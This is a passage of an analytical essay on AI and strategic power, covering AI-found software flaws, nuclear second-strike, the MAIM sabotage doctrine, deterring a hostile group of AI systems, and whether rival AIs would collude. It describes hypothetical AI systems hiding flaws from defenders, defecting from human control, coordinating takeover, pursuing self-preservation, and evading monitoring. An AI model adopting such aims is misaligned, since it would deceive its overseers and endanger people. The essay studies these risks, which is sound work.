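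So far, defenders seem to be coping. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was helping people find flaws more than carry out attacks. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That yearly rate is about two-thirds higher, which is bad but hardly a collapse of software defence.

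### When one side is far ahead

The 2026 figures can't show what would happen if a hostile group had much better AI than everyone else, because attackers and defenders used broadly similar models that year, and Glasswing gave some defenders early access to the best ones. This corresponds to the case in the 100-flaw example where both sides find the same 90.

The low share of exploited flaws is also weak evidence of what attackers could do if they tried harder. A criminal who wants a ransom needs only one flaw that works, but a group that wanted to disable a country might save up its flaws and use them all at once. The counts also include only attacks that somebody noticed, and a superhuman intruder would presumably be harder to notice.

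A hostile group might even be doing the defenders' security work. If the AI that is best at finding flaws secretly works for the other side, a report of no flaws may mean only that it hid the ones it could use. Defenders could use a model from another company to check the same code, but that model would find fewer flaws, since we are assuming the hostile AI is the best at finding them.

Such an attack would not necessarily settle a war. Defenders can disconnect important machines, restore others from backups, and run some equipment by hand. A group that took over every networked computer in a country would cause enormous damage, but its opponents might still have an army and nuclear weapons.

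### Retaliation after a first attack

A country has a *second-strike capability* if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike against it. Nuclear powers protect this ability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving launchers on land, and keeping several kinds of weapon so that no single attack can destroy them all. If retaliation is certain enough, a first strike makes no sense even for a country with far better weapons.

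An attacker would have to be nearly perfect to disarm such a country. Suppose the country has 1,000 warheads and the attacker can disable each one with 99% reliability. On average, ten will survive. To have a 90% chance that none survives, the attacker could fail no more than about once in 9,500 attempts. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. But a flaw in the command system could disable every weapon at once, so it matters a great deal that governments can keep those systems off outside networks.

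IAPS considers an exotic alternative in which tiny drones set off small explosions to block the missiles' launch mechanisms. It thinks this would be unlikely to succeed completely and might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. This judgement applies mainly to early superintelligence, since nobody can say much about what a later one might invent.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several inventions that could weaken a second strike. Better sensors might reveal submarines or find every mobile launcher, and a missile shield might stop any missiles that survived a first strike. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner imagining robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Those factories would have to be built first, and rivals would probably notice. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that the United States spent heavily on missile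 defence during the Cold War without making its enemies' missiles useless.

They also describe weapons that would leave nuclear deterrence intact but still give their owner great power, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. The victim could threaten nuclear retaliation, but it might not know who attacked it, and might not want to start a nuclear war over the loss of infrastructure. A second-strike capability therefore protects well against annihilation, but much less reliably against lesser attacks.

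In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) say that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. A government would regard the loss of ten cities as a disaster, but a group of AI systems might not care as long as the warheads missed its computers. Ten surviving warheads could therefore deter a state but fail to deter the group.

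### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a kind of deterrence that targets AI directly. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning is simple:

1. A state that races to build superintelligence will either lose control of it or keep control.
2. Its rivals are in danger either way, from the AI in the first case and from the state in the second.
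3. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish.
4. Each state expects this, so none of them makes a serious attempt to get far ahead.

Rivals would start by spying and secretly interfering with the AI's training. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, then threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on clear warning steps, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, so that no state attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

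IAPS divides the proposal into three claims and estimates how likely each one is, assuming that the earlier ones hold. For simplicity, it imagines that the United States is ahead and China is the rival:

| Claim | Probability | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons may protect it, and many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence |
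| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or carry on in protected data centres |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and small changes to each number would change it a lot. Still, it is much lower than one would expect for something that supposedly already exists.

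Deciding when to act is also difficult. Unlike a nuclear launch, AI progress is gradual, so the leading state could add a few chips each month without ever giving its rivals an obvious reason to attack. IAPS replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

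Rivals may have no time to react if AI improves very quickly, but if it improves slowly, they may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. IAPS thinks an advance over months or years would leave time to notice and respond.

Sabotage also requires weak security. IAPS notes that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies to avoid the highest level of protection, so that foreign governments can see what they are doing and interfere if necessary. But the same weakness could help thieves steal a dangerous model, and it would not help a country defend its software against hostile AI.

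Patell and Guest offer a less violent alternative, in which the United States convinces its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. They admit that this is difficult, because a country may not keep its promise once it is overwhelmingly powerful, and its leaders may change. But rivals wouldn't need complete reassurance, since they are uncertain whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

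MAIM could make a society of hostile specialists less likely by stopping any state from getting far enough ahead to build one. It is much less useful once the society exists, because it threatens the government that owns the project, and a group that had escaped that government's control would have its own reasons to go ahead. The group might also be running on ordinary commercial services, which MAIM deliberately excludes as targets.

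### Threatening an opponent without cities

A threat works only if the other side has something to lose. Suppose that a hostile group values victory at *W* and a peaceful existence at *K*, and gets nothing if it attacks and fails. If an attack has a probability *q* of succeeding, the group does better to stay peaceful when

*K* > *q* × *W*

If *W* is 100 and *K* is 30, the group should attack only if it has more than a 30% chance of winning. If it expects people to delete it soon whatever it does, *K* may be only 2, and a 3% chance of winning is enough. Stronger threats don't help in that case. To deter the group, people would have to promise it something worth keeping, and it would have to believe them. Similarly, in the confrontation game in the first section, an AI that expects an attack has more reason to fight.

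A group of AI systems has no population, but it needs chips, electricity, cooling and people or robots to make repairs. Destroying one data centre would hurt it less than losing a city hurts a country, because copies elsewhere would keep running and stored copies could start again on new hardware, but destroying most of the world's data centres would hurt it badly. Whether it would care about its own survival depends on its goals, but almost any ambitious goal requires some of its members to keep running.

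The threat to switch off AI is less believable because people need the same computers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect businesses, infrastructure and armies to become so dependent on AI that switching it off would be like switching off the power grid. If switching off AI would do a hundredth as much harm as losing to a hostile group, and would certainly prevent that loss, a government should do it once it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the group is hostile. If society depends on AI so heavily that switching it off would do a fifth as much harm, the threshold rises to 20%, and a group would be safe as long as the government's estimate stayed at or below that.

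The threat would also lose force if the group grew large enough to protect itself from being switched off, as Karnofsky expects.

Nuclear weapons are an extreme example of this problem. IAPS says that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could severely damage power grids and electronics across the United States, including data centres, and set AI development back by years. This would threaten an AI group, but it would also be a catastrophe for the people living below, so a government would be unlikely to do it to its own country on a suspicion.

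The dependence would be mutual, though. A group that relied on people to run power stations and make chips couldn't destroy the human economy without destroying its own supplies. It could attack without losing them only after it had robots or loyal humans to do that work. Until then, each side could do great harm to the other but would suffer badly from doing so, roughly as in nuclear deterrence.

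Allies would also give the group's opponents something to threaten. The government in the first section that traded a factory for drones has cities and a population to protect, and its leaders want to survive. Other states could therefore deter it in the usual way, even if the AI systems advising it had no fear of their own. But if the ally had nuclear weapons, its second-strike capability would protect the group too.

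Even a threat that the group believed might fail, since none of the AI models in Payne's nuclear crisis games ever gave in.

### Rival AI systems and the balance of power

The most popular reply to stories of AI takeover is that other AI systems would exist alongside the hostile ones. If many companies and governments have powerful AI, the others can join forces against any one that becomes dangerous, as the European powers eventually did against Napoleon. Their AI systems could patch software, look for the hostile group's suppliers, and advise people who would otherwise be outclassed.

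Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about new military technology. But in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* he argues that it fails if the AI systems collectively want something different from what people want and are willing to cooperate with one another. The rival systems would then add to the enemy's strength, and the relevant comparison would be between the total number and resources of AI systems and those of humans.

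Defenders could lose their advantage even if most of their AI systems stayed loyal. Suppose a hostile group has 30% of the world's AI capability and systems loyal to humans have the other 70%. Each defection weakens one side and strengthens the other, so the two sides become equal if systems with 20% of the world's capability defect, which is less than a third of the loyal share. If systems merely refused to help, those with 40% would have to do so. When a few models do most of the world's AI work, a single model could easily account for 20%.

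Karnofsky's reply assumes that the systems would cooperate, without arguing for it. He says little about how they would coordinate, except that they have many options, such as email. Communicating would be easy for them, but agreeing on what they want and trusting one another to stick to it could be much harder.

Copies of one model have the best chance of sharing a purpose. They have had the same training, each can predict fairly well what the others would do, and they don't need to bargain if they all want the same outcome. But even identical copies can have conflicting goals. Copies that want one particular company to become rich all want the same thing, but if each copy wants to keep itself running, they may end up competing for hardware.

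Copies also work for different people. One may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, and if both mainly want to do their assigned jobs, they are opponents. Specialists' goals could differ even more, because the extra training that makes one copy a diplomat and another a weapons designer may also change what they want. A group with more varied skills might therefore be less united.

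Models from different makers have less in common. They learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may still resemble one another more than their makers intended. Escaping human control might also serve all their goals. But two models can have goals that differ from ours and from each other's. If one model's goal is to fill the world with a particular kind of factory and the other's is to preserve itself, their goals overlap only in removing whoever is in the way.

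That may be enough for an alliance. The Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards wanted very different futures for Mexico, but together they destroyed the Aztec capital. An alliance of AI systems would need to last only until people had lost. But its members could foresee that the strongest might turn on the rest after the victory, just as Patell and Guest's overwhelmingly powerful state could break its earlier promises. A weaker AI system might prefer a world run by people, who at least need its work, to one run by a stronger AI that doesn't.

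AI systems might solve this problem better than governments can. They could perhaps inspect one another's code, or jointly build a successor committed to a compromise. But people could also make offers, such as a secure future for any system that exposed a plot. The betrayal that won o3 its Diplomacy game is a small reason to doubt that AI systems from different companies would naturally trust each other, though the game's rules reward betrayal.

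Recruiting other systems would also be risky. Suppose a hostile model has to recruit ten models from different makers, and each has a 20% chance of reporting the approach to its developers. If their decisions are independent, the plot has about an 11% chance of staying secret. If the ten models are so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance is 80%. It would also be 80% with a million copies of one model, since they would all respond the same way.

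For the same reason, a thousand copies of one model are poorly suited to monitoring a thousand other copies, while a few models with different training could be much more useful. They would have to be nearly as capable as the systems they monitored, or they might misinterpret what those systems were doing. But keeping several developers that close in capability is risky. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that competition could push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, so the rivalry that makes independent monitors available could also lead to more dangerous systems.
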